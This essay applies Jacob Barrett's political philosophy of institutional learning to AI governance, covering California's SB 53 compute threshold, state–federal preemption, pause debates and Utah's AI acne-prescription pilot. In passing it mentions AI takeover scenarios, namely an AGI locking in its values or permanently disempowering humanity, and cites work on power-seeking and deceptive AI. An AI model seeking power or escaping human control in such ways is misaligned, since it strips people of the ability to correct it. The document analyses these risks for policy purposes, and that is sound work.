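# Jacob Barrett's Political Philosophy and the Governance of Existential and AI Risk

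## What Barrett has written, and how much of it is about AI

Jacob Barrett is a political philosopher who works on how societies can improve their institutions when the effects of a given change are hard to predict. Barrett completed a doctorate in 2020, according to the University of Arizona's page *Jacob Barrett*, with a dissertation called "Social Ideals and Social Reform" under the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. Barrett then held research posts at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Barrett's CV lists an assistant professorship in philosophy at Vanderbilt University from August 2023, with a secondary post in political science.

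On Vanderbilt University's page *Jacob Barrett*, Barrett describes most of this research as connected to "questions about social reform or improvement", such as what makes institutions better or worse and when individuals should help to change them. Barrett also reports a special interest in how institutions evolve over the long run and how they affect foreigners, animals and future generations. Barrett doesn't mention uncertainty there, but it is a recurring subject of the papers. Barrett wrote in 2020 about how hard it is to foresee the effects of reforms that interact, and in 2023 about using experiments to discover such effects. A 2024 article is about what a government may do when people are unsure about morality.

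Legislators who write rules for AI are in a similar position. They have to regulate a technology that changes while they draft, and they can't be sure what the rules will do once companies and other governments respond. This similarity makes Barrett's work relevant to AI governance, but it is an inference, because Barrett has not published a paper on the subject. Almost all of Barrett's known statements about AI are in about a dozen sentences of one co-authored chapter.

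### The chapter and its vocabulary

The chapter began as a working paper, *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022), which proposed a research field by listing the questions political philosophers would face if the very long-term effects of institutions mattered a great deal. Barrett and Andreas Schmidt, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, then revised the paper, swapped the order of their names, and published it in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

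Schmidt and Barrett (2023) hedge more in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, their manuscript of the published chapter, than in the version from a year earlier. They added "May" to the heading "Institutions Affect the Long Run", and in the last sentence of the main text they changed the stakes from "very high" to "may be" very high. Where the versions differ, the later one is the better guide to what Barrett thinks.

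In the chapter, Schmidt and Barrett define an institution as a social practice in which rules govern how people's behaviour fits together. The definition covers formal institutions, such as laws and public policies, and informal ones, such as norms and conventions. A law that requires AI developers to report accidents is therefore an institution, and so is a custom among engineers of admitting to them. The two kinds often depend on each other. Schmidt and Barrett note, for example, that people may obey a law only where social norms support it. For reasons of space, they focus on formal institutions.

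Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time (weak longtermism) or the key one (strong longtermism). The usual case for it is that future people matter morally, and their well-being does not count for less merely because it comes later; that there may be enormous numbers of them; and that people alive now can sometimes predictably affect how the future goes. Schmidt and Barrett repeat an estimate of 10^14 expected future people if humanity stays on Earth, or ten thousand for every person alive today, but advise taking such figures with "a heavy grain of salt". They also distinguish "medium" longtermism, which looks a few thousand years ahead, from "full" longtermism, which looks millions or billions of years ahead.

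Institutional longtermism applies the idea to laws and policies. In 2022 it was defined as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or the key one, "when building or shaping institutions". The published definition is milder and says that people should often give significant weight to expected long-term effects when they morally evaluate institutions. "Often" is deliberately vague, and "expected" leaves room for someone who is averse to risk or who ignores very tiny probabilities. A person could accept the published definition and still judge most institutions mainly by what they do for people now, as long as they seriously considered the long term where it was at stake.

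Schmidt and Barrett avoid the last term, "existential risk", although it is the one most common in writing about AI. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes extinction and comparable losses that humanity could never reverse, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. In a footnote, they explain that longtermists also talk about "trajectory changes", meaning changes to how well the future goes if humanity survives, and that the fuzzy line between these and existential risks short of extinction often confuses people. They changed their minds about the term after the working paper, where they had used it freely.

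For AI the fuzzy zone is large. If an AI system permanently took over the world's governments but left everyone alive, that would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Schmidt and Barrett's own footnote also gives an advanced AI "permanently disempowering humanity" as an example of what the term is meant to include. But in their preferred vocabulary it would be a terrible trajectory change, because nobody would have gone extinct. Institutions built to prevent extinction might do nothing about it. Since nearly everyone else in AI governance says "existential risk" and the phrase is hard to avoid, the following sections use it in Ord's wide sense and use "extinction risk" for extinction only.

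### The direct statements about AI

Schmidt and Barrett first mention AI in a list of possible sources of extinction risk, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and cite Ord. They give no probability and do not explain how AI could cause extinction. They later include AI in a similar list of pressing dangers, where they suggest that a concern with extinction might favour an "urgent" approach, which means setting up institutions as soon as possible to deal with such dangers.

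The most substantial passage is about lock-in, a state of affairs that blocks later change. It describes two ways AI could cause it. In the first, which comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, a dictator might use AI-driven surveillance and life-extending technology to hold power and impose their own goals for a very long time. Surveillance would catch opponents early, and a ruler who didn't age would need no successor. The second comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as wide as a person's, might become so powerful that the goals or values it started with stay fixed for the long term. The danger in this case comes from the goals its makers gave it, even if none of them wanted to rule.

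Schmidt and Barrett conclude that if such a lock-in happens, it is crucial that good institutions and values are in place when it does. This is the chapter's closest connection between AI and Barrett's main interest, institutional improvement. But they don't say how likely a lock-in is, or which institutions would count as good ones at that point.

They come closest to making a recommendation when they discuss international politics. Effective action on climate change, pandemics and AI safety "likely requires international action", they write, citing Ord again. They then return to Caplan, who worries that centralised political authority raises the risk of a permanent totalitarian government. They ask whether longtermists should want more or less international coordination, and of what sort, but don't answer. Both supporters and opponents of a world AI regulator could therefore quote the passage.

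AI governance has its own two-sentence entry in the list of open questions at the end. Its argument is that AI presents "both vast opportunities and risks" for longtermists, so AI governance should be an important area for "targeted interventions", and political philosophers could contribute. The entry in the working paper was about AGI. The published version broadens the topic considerably, to AI in general, without commenting on the change.

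In the working paper, Barrett and Schmidt explain "targeted" more fully by sorting institutional reforms along two scales. A targeted reform aims at a specific threat or outcome, while a broad one improves general conditions, for instance by making political decisions better across the board. An urgent reform is meant for now, and a patient one aims at good institutions eventually, however long that takes. They cite Barrett's own 2020 proposal, to make institutions better at improving themselves, as an example of broad and patient reform. They class AI governance as targeted, and the danger of extinction is a reason for urgency. This suggests that the approach most associated with Barrett is the opposite, on both scales, of what AI seems to call for. Barrett and Schmidt say they favour work of every kind, so the approach may still be useful for AI, but that needs to be argued.

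The remaining mentions of AI illustrate other points. Schmidt and Barrett use the example of a donation to an AI safety organisation, which may have only a tiny chance of making a huge difference, to show why longtermism for individual donors might depend on chasing tiny probabilities. They think institutions can often avoid this problem. They also suggest that AI safety work might prevent near-term injustice, such as algorithmic discrimination. In a footnote, they correct what they call a common misconception, that longtermists want to bring sentient digital beings into existence. They write that longtermists more typically mention such beings to show how large a future population could be, and so how much depends on the future going well.

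Nearly all the claims about danger in these passages come from other writers, as the authors acknowledge. The chapter offers no new evidence that AI could lock in a dictator or drive humanity extinct, and readers who doubt this will find the arguments in Caplan, MacAskill and Ord. Barrett could help with the later question of how people should go about building institutions to deal with such a danger, if it exists, when they are deeply uncertain about what works.

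### The rest of the publication list

In June 2026, PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, had 22 entries for Barrett, including one working-paper duplicate. AI does not appear in any of the titles or in the summaries shown there. The subjects include inequality, the nature of well-being, ethical veganism, punishment in a society without government, and a theorem about when diverse groups outperform groups of more competent individuals. An article on philanthropy and democracy is forthcoming.

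The 2023 CV shows the same pattern. Barrett lists social and political philosophy, normative ethics, and the combined field of philosophy, politics and economics as areas of expertise. Barrett spoke at the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre in 2023, but the talk was the one on philanthropy. At Oxford, Barrett ran reading groups on institutions and longtermism, representing future generations, global governance, and public critiques of longtermism.

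The edited volume (Greaves and colleagues) is a partial exception. A library catalogue files it under "artificial intelligence" and "existential risk", and it includes a chapter by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power and one by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales on deceit and misalignment in machine learning. Barrett co-edited the volume and co-wrote its introduction, which summarises every contribution and so adds a few sentences on AI to Barrett's own writing. But summarising a chapter does not mean endorsing it, and the volume includes critics of longtermism as well as supporters.

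The works that bear most on AI governance are therefore about other things:

- Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, asks which changes to unjust institutions would really promote justice, and how theorists could find out.
- Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, examine policy trials as a route to social progress; Allen Buchanan is a philosopher, now emeritus at Duke University.
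- Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, takes on the assumption that justice comes before doing good when people judge institutions; a journal version followed in 2025.
- Schmidt and Barrett, in the agenda chapter, connect longtermism with justice, equality, freedom, legitimacy and democracy.
- Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, surveys in a short book what a picture of perfect justice is good for.

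### Telling Barrett's claims from inferences

Barrett has written so little about AI that it would be easy to credit Barrett with opinions Barrett has never expressed. To avoid this, the following sections use "Barrett argues", or the same phrase with a co-author's name added, only for what those people wrote. They attribute other claims to the people who made them, even when Barrett cites those claims with approval. The phrases "by inference" and "applied to AI" mark steps from Barrett's general arguments to AI. Barrett has not taken these steps in print and might reject some of them.

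In their passage on lock-in, Schmidt and Barrett write that good institutions would be crucial if an AGI's values became fixed. This gives some support to delaying AGI until governments have better institutions, because it makes the state of institutions at one particular moment matter enormously. But the case for delay needs several more premises, none of which Schmidt and Barrett defend for AI. Governments would have to be able to enforce a delay. Institutions would have to improve in the meantime rather than stagnate or get worse. And the powers needed to enforce the delay must not themselves help somebody lock in a bad regime, which is the danger Caplan describes. A person who accepts everything in Schmidt and Barrett's chapter could support or oppose a delay, depending on what they believe about governments and the technology.

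## Complexity and the case for institutions that can learn

Barrett distrusts long-range forecasts about institutions, and a case for delaying AGI depends on such a forecast. Barrett gives the reasons for this distrust in the 2020 paper on social reform, which compares two ways of deciding what to change. A problem solver identifies a particular injustice, traces its causes and proposes a remedy. An ideal theorist first works out the most just set of institutions people could ever reach, then looks for steps towards it. Barrett thinks neither approach is enough, because institutions interact.

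The paper leaves the standard of justice open. Anyone who evaluates a reform has to predict its outcome and then judge that outcome by a utilitarian, libertarian or other standard. Barrett writes only about the prediction, so his argument presumably also applies to people who want something other than justice from a reform, such as fewer AI accidents.

### Two kinds of complexity

Combinatorial complexity means that an institution's effect depends on the other institutions and conditions around it. Generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but Barrett warns that having both could make the programmes unsustainable. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a similar result about markets in the 1950s. When a market can't meet every condition for efficiency, failing two conditions may be better than failing only one. A country that copies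 the features of a perfect society one at a time could therefore get worse along the way.

Transitional complexity means that one change makes later changes easier, harder or impossible. Even if open borders and generous welfare would work well together, the order in which they were introduced could matter, since some evidence suggests that immigration weakens public support for welfare. Barrett describes two common patterns. In lock-in, a reform creates interest groups strong enough to defend it against further change. In backlash, a reform provokes people into reversing or undercutting it, as happened with the prohibition of alcohol and the Fugitive Slave Act.

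Barrett writes that problem solving would be the perfect approach without these two kinds of complexity. Reformers could fix wages, then schools, then immigration, and each repair would add to the others. But because of complexity, a series of successful repairs can lead to a worse society or a dead end. Ideal theorists are therefore right to ask reformers to look at the whole system and the long run, though complexity also makes both very hard to see.

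### Why the ideal is out of sight

Barrett takes the first half of this argument from Gaus, who called the problem error inflation. Predictive models of society are always somewhat wrong, but people can correct them when they concern existing institutions. If people predict that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment and it doesn't, they can revise the model. They can't do this for institutions that nobody has tried. A mistake about one feature then spreads to the features connected with it, and people use the faulty model to think about still more distant arrangements. Barrett concludes that people should trust a prediction about changing the minimum wage or the corporate tax rate more than a prediction about changing both. They should trust a prediction about market socialism much less, and have almost no confidence in predictions about a society redesigned to end every kind of injustice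 at once.

To use an example that is not Barrett's, ten yes-or-no rules can be combined into 2^10, or 1,024, possible packages. If the effects of the rules simply added up, a legislature could learn the effects of every package by measuring the ten rules separately. If any rule can alter the effects of the others, it might have to test all 1,024 packages, which would take about a thousand years at one a year. Barrett acknowledges in a footnote that real rules are less entangled than this, borrowing Herbert Simon's phrase "nearly decomposable" for systems whose parts are roughly independent in the short run. His argument requires only that rules interact enough to make the ideal hard to identify, but not so much that deliberate reform is hopeless.

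Barrett then extends error inflation to time. Mistakes about next week carry over into forecasts for next year. Anyone forecasting institutions over the long term also has to account for backlash, lock-in, wars and inventions, and Barrett finds it implausible that anyone could have foreseen what the printing press or the internet would do to institutions. To use another calculation that is not Barrett's, suppose someone forecasts a path of five successive steps, and each forecast has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The chance of getting the whole path right is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The forecaster might still be right about the destination, since several paths can lead to the same place, but an ideal theorist who wants to know which step to take now needs the path as well.

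Ideal theory therefore requires people to know which arrangements are feasible, which of those is most just, and which present changes lead towards it. Barrett claims that nobody can know these things confidently enough to justify giving up improvements available today. That claim depends on how much confidence is needed to justify such a sacrifice. Someone who would accept a small present loss for an uncertain long-term gain could agree with everything Barrett says about complexity and still find some use for the ideal.

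### Better at getting better

Barrett's alternative starts from the fact that people judge changes better after making them than before. On this view, a proposed reform is a hypothesis that may be "worth a try", and part of its value is what people will learn from it. A reform that does less good now is sometimes the better choice because people will learn more from it. Barrett calls institutions more progressive the faster and more reliably they will keep improving, and argues that reformers should weigh present justice against progressiveness rather than against progress towards an ideal.

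Progressiveness has three parts: experimentation, learning, and selection. A society has to experiment by trying a range of promising reforms. It has to learn from the results, which requires ways to monitor its own reforms, gather information from other societies, and remember what it found. It also needs a selection mechanism that keeps what works and removes what fails. A society can learn without being able to select. For example, a government may know that a programme has failed but be unable to end it because the people who benefit from it can block the vote.

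Barrett thinks an institution that solves a problem should be stable for as long as it does so, and hopes to arrange matters so that lock-in protects successful institutions while failing ones face backlash. Barrett also considers some experiments impermissible, for instance because they impose severe risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Experiments that risk irreversible harm need a separate discussion.

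Barrett discusses two existing models of how institutions might learn. In experimental democracy, citizens and representatives deliberate, vote for a reform, watch what happens, and vote again. In a polycentric system, such as a federation, several jurisdictions try different rules at the same time, copy one another's successes, and compete for residents or followers. Barrett declines to choose between the models and thinks they differ mainly in emphasis. Experimental democrats accept some local variety, and polycentrists want an overarching body that shares information and limits the harm jurisdictions do to one another.

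In reply to the objection that progressiveness is as hard to predict as justice, Barrett argues that reformers don't need to identify the ideally progressive society. They can look for particular faults in how their own society learns and fix those. For example, politicians have reason to oversell a reform to get it passed, and then to prevent anyone from checking whether it worked. A country can tackle that problem without knowing what a perfect government would look like. Barrett admits that such repairs might lead away from the best long-run outcome, but argues that the risk is smaller than when pursuing ideal justice, because a society that understands its institutions better can usually correct itself.

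The reply is plausible, but Barrett supports that "usually" with reasoning and no data. Combinatorial complexity also applies to changes meant to make institutions more progressive. Suppose a government requires companies to report accidents and fines them heavily for each one. Either measure alone might improve safety, but together they give companies a reason to hide accidents, and the government may learn less than it did before. People who try to make institutions more progressive therefore have to test those changes too.

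### The dispute over ideal theory

The philosopher Jeffrey Carroll accepts part of the diagnosis. *Dynamic Ideal Theory* (Carroll 2021), a doctoral dissertation, argues that a fixed ideal is inadequate because theorists know too little and the social world keeps changing. Carroll proposes keeping the ideal but revising it along the way. In a published reply to Barrett, Carroll reviews the resources ideal theorists have for coping with complexity and argues that, although some work better than others, together they are enough.

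Barrett returned to the dispute in the 2026 book on ideal and non-ideal theory. One of the book's four main questions is whether the ideal gives reformers a long-term target, and Barrett still thinks it mostly doesn't. Against Carroll, Barrett argues that admitting that the target will move is no reason to pursue it, since steps towards the current ideal may lead away from a later one and may be hard to reverse. Barrett compares reformers to doctors in a pandemic who have several new drugs, one of which would end it while the others may do harm. The doctors should run trials first, even though this rules out the ideal outcome of giving everyone the right drug at once.

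The book softens the 2020 view without reversing it. In 2020 Barrett gave ideal theory "little (if any) place" in thinking about long-term reform. In 2026 Barrett allows that a guess about the ideal may carry mild weight, roughly as a tie-breaker, and that imagining a perfect society can help people notice problems or think of new solutions. Barrett also hopes that some philosophers will keep working on it. The objection about moving targets has grown from a footnote into a main argument, with some new evidence that the best forecasters do little better than chance on social questions more than about five to ten years ahead. Barrett and Carroll still disagree about how much certain benefit people should give up now for a goal they expect to revise.

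### A compute threshold in California

One way to apply the argument to AI is to examine how well a law works once its assumptions are out of date. A good test case is a law that covers models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

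The legislators expected the definition to become outdated, so by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it.

Four weeks before that deadline, the definition already seemed outdated. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California counts reinforcement learning and other later training toward the threshold, but McCandlish's figure already includes them, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there adds that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could still be above the threshold.

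If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the law, since training one such model is enough. But the duties to report new releases and incidents apply only to frontier models. Anthropic could release two models of similar ability and have to report only one of them to the state. A company that reached the frontier of capability through efficient training alone would have nothing to report. The same gap affects unreleased models, because large developers have to send summaries of internal-use risks to the state only for frontier models. Anthropic's charts of its own progress include three unreleased models from the second half of 2026, according to 机器之心.

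The threshold was a reasonable choice in 2025, because it is a simple number and a developer can estimate compute before training starts. But using it as a stand-in for danger assumes that capable models will keep needing that much compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less. If a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations to train later takes a third as many, the law no longer covers it, even though it is just as capable.

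Of Barrett's three parts, SB 53 is strongest on learning and weakest on selection. An earlier version let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns and substituted the yearly recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. If the state now finds that its threshold is wrong, it needs a new act of the Legislature to change it.

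The law also leaves a gap in what the Department of Technology can learn. The department needs to know whether models below the threshold are dangerous, but the law only encourages developers to report incidents with such models. Companies may therefore withhold the evidence that would show the threshold is too high.

One can infer that a learning institution would first require brief reports on models somewhat below the compute threshold, including their compute, test results and any serious incidents. It would try other criteria alongside compute and compare how well each identified the models that caused trouble. It would also decide in advance what happens when the threshold fails. For example, if a model below the threshold matched the abilities of those above it, an agency could lower the threshold for a year unless the Legislature objected. The drawbacks are that companies would be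 less sure of their duties when they start training, and that they would lobby the agency. Barrett worries about interest groups capturing institutions, so the Legislature's reluctance to delegate has some justification.

Replacing compute with another single number would repeat the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, which is the sort of built-in trigger that SB 53 lacks. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss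 alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes monitoring the companies themselves by measuring how much AI research their AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies use their compute. A regulator could add these measurements to its list, though it should be wary of letting a company it regulates choose them. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to check the measurements.

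### Fifty states and no referee

California's law may look better as one experiment among several. The think tank Brookings calls the state "the test bed for frontier model governance", which starts with transparency and gathers evidence for later rules. But states' power to keep experimenting is in dispute. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (October 2026) reports that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, states have written their own, and the White House wants to stop them. Since December 2025, the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

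The states provide variety, but they are less well placed to learn from it, at least about the worst risks. Two states with different speed limits can compare their crash rates because most cars stay near home. An AI company, however, usually offers the same model across the country, so people in strict and lenient states face much the same danger. States can still compare practical matters such as what compliance costs and whether companies file useful reports. Selection may also go wrong, since a state could use weak rules to attract developers while people elsewhere bear most of the risk.

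Polycentrists want an overarching body for these problems. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and such an incident could spread beyond California. The country has local experiments but no such body, and if the federal government cancelled the state laws without replacing them, the country would have neither.

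A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would add federal oversight of AI but suspend many of the states' experiments in regulating it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means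 for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard could follow.

An experimental democrat could defend the draft as a single national trial, with audits and an end date that makes Congress decide again. A polycentrist would keep the audits and let states add to them. Barrett doesn't settle which is better, but transitional complexity counts against the freeze. During those three years, states would lose staff and momentum, and companies that liked the freeze would organise to extend it. Three years is also a long time for this technology. Epoch AI estimated that leading models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5.

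SB 53 contains a small version of the layered system that polycentrists want. It overrides local rules on frontier models, so the state acts as a kind of referee for its cities and counties. It also lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if California has approved that standard as equivalent to or stricter than its own. If the federal standard later became too weak, the state would have to withdraw its approval.

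## When to experiment and when to hold back

Barrett defends experiments with institutions, and a compute threshold like California's is one. A company that releases a model to see how people will use it is experimenting with a technology, and Barrett's defense does not justify doing that with risky products. A strict rule can be as much an experiment as a lax one. If a government banned some class of AI model for a year, recorded the effects, and then decided whether to renew the ban, it would be closer to Barrett's method than a government that left companies alone and kept no records.

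The two sorts of experiment often overlap, because a rule that permits a release also exposes people to the product. Institutional experiments therefore need limits too. In 2020 Barrett gave two examples of experiments that nobody should run: those that impose severe risks on people who don't bear them voluntarily, and those that systematically burden groups that are already disadvantaged. Barrett also wrote that flexible experimentation requires "a reluctance to implement policies that are difficult to reverse". But Barrett thinks people should sometimes close off options, for instance to protect a reform that works.

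Barrett doesn't specify how severe a risk has to be, or what counts as bearing it voluntarily. Taken literally, the limit on severe risks would forbid a great deal. A higher speed limit can kill pedestrians, and nobody asks each of them for permission. No AI developer could get the consent of everyone a catastrophe might kill, and future people can't consent to anything. But a ban on AI might also kill people by delaying treatments they need. Many people think withholding a benefit is less bad than imposing a risk, and they could accept the ban for that reason. Still, we can infer from these cases that individual consent can't settle what to do about such widespread dangers, and that somebody has to compare the risks on both sides.

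### Four ways an experiment can go wrong

Barrett and Buchanan argue for social experimentation because it can resolve uncertainty both about how to reach a goal and about which goals are worth pursuing. A town that closes its centre to cars for a summer might learn how to reduce traffic, and its residents might discover that they care more about quiet than about parking.

The chapter then identifies four problems and argues that certain injustices can make all of them worse. The examples below come from other writers or are inferences.

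An experiment may not produce relevant information. The ethicist MacKay, in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, warns against assuming that a trial's results in one place will hold in another. Barrett noted in 2020 that a radical reform changes so many things that it is hard to tell which caused the result, while a small pilot may not work the same way across a whole society. As a compromise, Barrett suggested modest changes on a fairly large scale. Injustice distorts the information further when officials listen to some people more than others. A housing trial will look like a success if nobody records the complaints of poor tenants.

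The selection bias problem is that people may never run the experiments that would teach them most. One reason is that many people dislike trials. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes research covering 16 studies and 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies but disapproved of a randomised trial to compare them. Powerful groups can also block trials that threaten them. This suggests that AI companies will volunteer for mild rules and fight severe ones, so governments will gather evidence mainly about the mild ones.

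Even a good experiment may fail to change anything. Barrett and Buchanan call this the uptake problem. MacKay points out that policymakers may ignore the findings or cancel the experiment before it ends. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1991), whose work Barrett cites, described one cause, the "overadvocacy trap", in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, a paper from 1971. Supporters who oversell a programme, which Barrett also warns against, have reason to fear an honest evaluation. Administrators have reason to fear it too, because it can show how well they do their jobs. The problem is worse where the people who profit from a failed policy also have the power to keep it.

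Finally, an experiment may carry unacceptable risks. MacKay's example is microcredit programmes, which lend money to women to empower them but may also expose them to more violence. *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation* (2015) observes that social experiments often create winners and losers without the consent of everyone affected. In an unjust society, the losers are likely to be people who were in no position to refuse.

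Barrett and Buchanan conclude that people should keep experimenting but expect less from it, and should try to create conditions in which it works better. They think experimentation may even be regressive under severe injustice, so a society that wants any sort of progress has to remedy or mitigate the injustices that undermine its experiments. People can take some steps toward this, such as publishing data and protecting whistleblowers, without experimenting first. The advice is therefore not entirely circular, even though a society may need experiments to find out how to reduce injustice. Those steps seem a good place to start with AI, because a few companies hold most of the information about their models and largely decide who else sees it. Whether or not that is unjust, it limits what a government can learn.

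### When a failure is final

Barrett's case for experimenting relies on people being able to correct their mistakes. But if an experiment destroys humanity, nobody is left to correct it or learn from it. Under a regime that nobody can remove, people could still see the mistake but not undo it.

A simple calculation, which is not Barrett's, shows how much this matters. Let *b* be the immediate benefit of a trial, *v* the value of what people learn from it, *p* the probability that it ends in ruin, and *L* the loss if it does. Compared with waiting, and assuming for now that waiting is safe, the trial pays only if

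*b* + *v* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose the benefit and the information together are worth as much as saving one in a thousand of the people now alive. If *L* counts only the lives of people alive today, the trial is worth running as long as the chance of ruin is below one in a thousand. If *L* also includes ten thousand future people for each person alive, a rough estimate that Schmidt and Barrett repeat with a warning, the chance has to be below about one in ten million. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI system that precisely. So a longtermist who accepts the ten-thousand figure would have to refuse almost any trial with a conceivable path to extinction, unless they ignore very tiny probabilities, as institutional longtermism allows.

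A small risk becomes large when it is repeated. If each trial has an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it falls below half at the 69th trial. Survivors would have weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, though they might well decide that the danger had been imaginary. Someone who initially thought a 1% risk and no risk equally likely should still think, after 100 safe trials, that there is about a 27% chance the risk was real.

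The calculation depends heavily on whether the trials' risks are independent. If the 1% reflects uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether one design is safe, then 100 trials of that design carry about the same total risk as one, because the first trial would reveal whether the design is dangerous. AI development is probably between this case and full independence. Successive models share many methods, but each has new abilities, and a safe record with weak systems doesn't prove that stronger ones are safe.

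For a danger of this sort, people have to rely on prediction, which Barrett gives good reason to distrust. The alternative is to look for trials that provide some of the same information without risking ruin. For AI, developers could test models on isolated networks, and governments could rehearse their response to an accident or try out a reporting rule before they need it. Governments can repeat a rehearsal, though it won't reveal everything a real accident would.

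### What waiting costs

Waiting isn't always safe. If waiting leaves in place some probability *q* of ruin that the trial would remove, the comparison becomes

*b* + *v* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

When *q* is larger than *p*, the trial is worth running even if it has no other benefit. Much of the argument over pausing AI is about which is larger.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks pausing AI development would be riskier than continuing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)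 illustrates the reasoning with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast, but only a 60% chance when somebody else gets there first, then stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic. But every company that considers itself the most careful can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. It therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing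 the race. Lifland and Amodei both want to slow down, and neither wants an authoritarian state to win. They disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe and whether a rival would agree to wait. Both questions call for long-range forecasts, which Barrett's arguments about complexity give reason to doubt.

A temporary ban can also become permanent through lock-in, if the officials who administer it and the companies it shields from competition organise to keep it. On Ord's wide definition, a permanent ban on a technology that humanity needed to flourish might even count as an existential catastrophe. This suggests that a pause should have an end date and a list of what people have to find out by then. Without the list, they may reach the date knowing no more than when they started.

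Campbell worried about this kind of postponement and warned against using the demand for rigorous evaluation as an excuse for inaction. Campbell's "experimenting society" would lean towards starting a new programme rather than commissioning a thorough study first. This approach suits the sort of programmes Campbell had in mind, such as school curricula and income support, because a government can end them if they fail, but it doesn't suit an experiment that might end in ruin.

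### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Two cases from 2026 and a hypothetical one show how differently experiments can handle risk, reversal and learning. In the mildest case, Utah let an AI system prescribe acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AI, run by Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

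The patients bear most of the medical risk, but they choose to use the service, and a doctor can usually treat the harm from an unsuitable acne cream. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company relaxes certain rules for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement. If the AI physically harms patients, they can still seek remedies under any law that the agreement doesn't waive. The policy is also easy to reverse, because the state can let the agreement lapse.

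If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These stages seem adequate for acne creams, but they would be a poor test of an AI that prescribed more dangerous drugs, because a drug that killed one patient in a thousand would probably cause no deaths among the 500.

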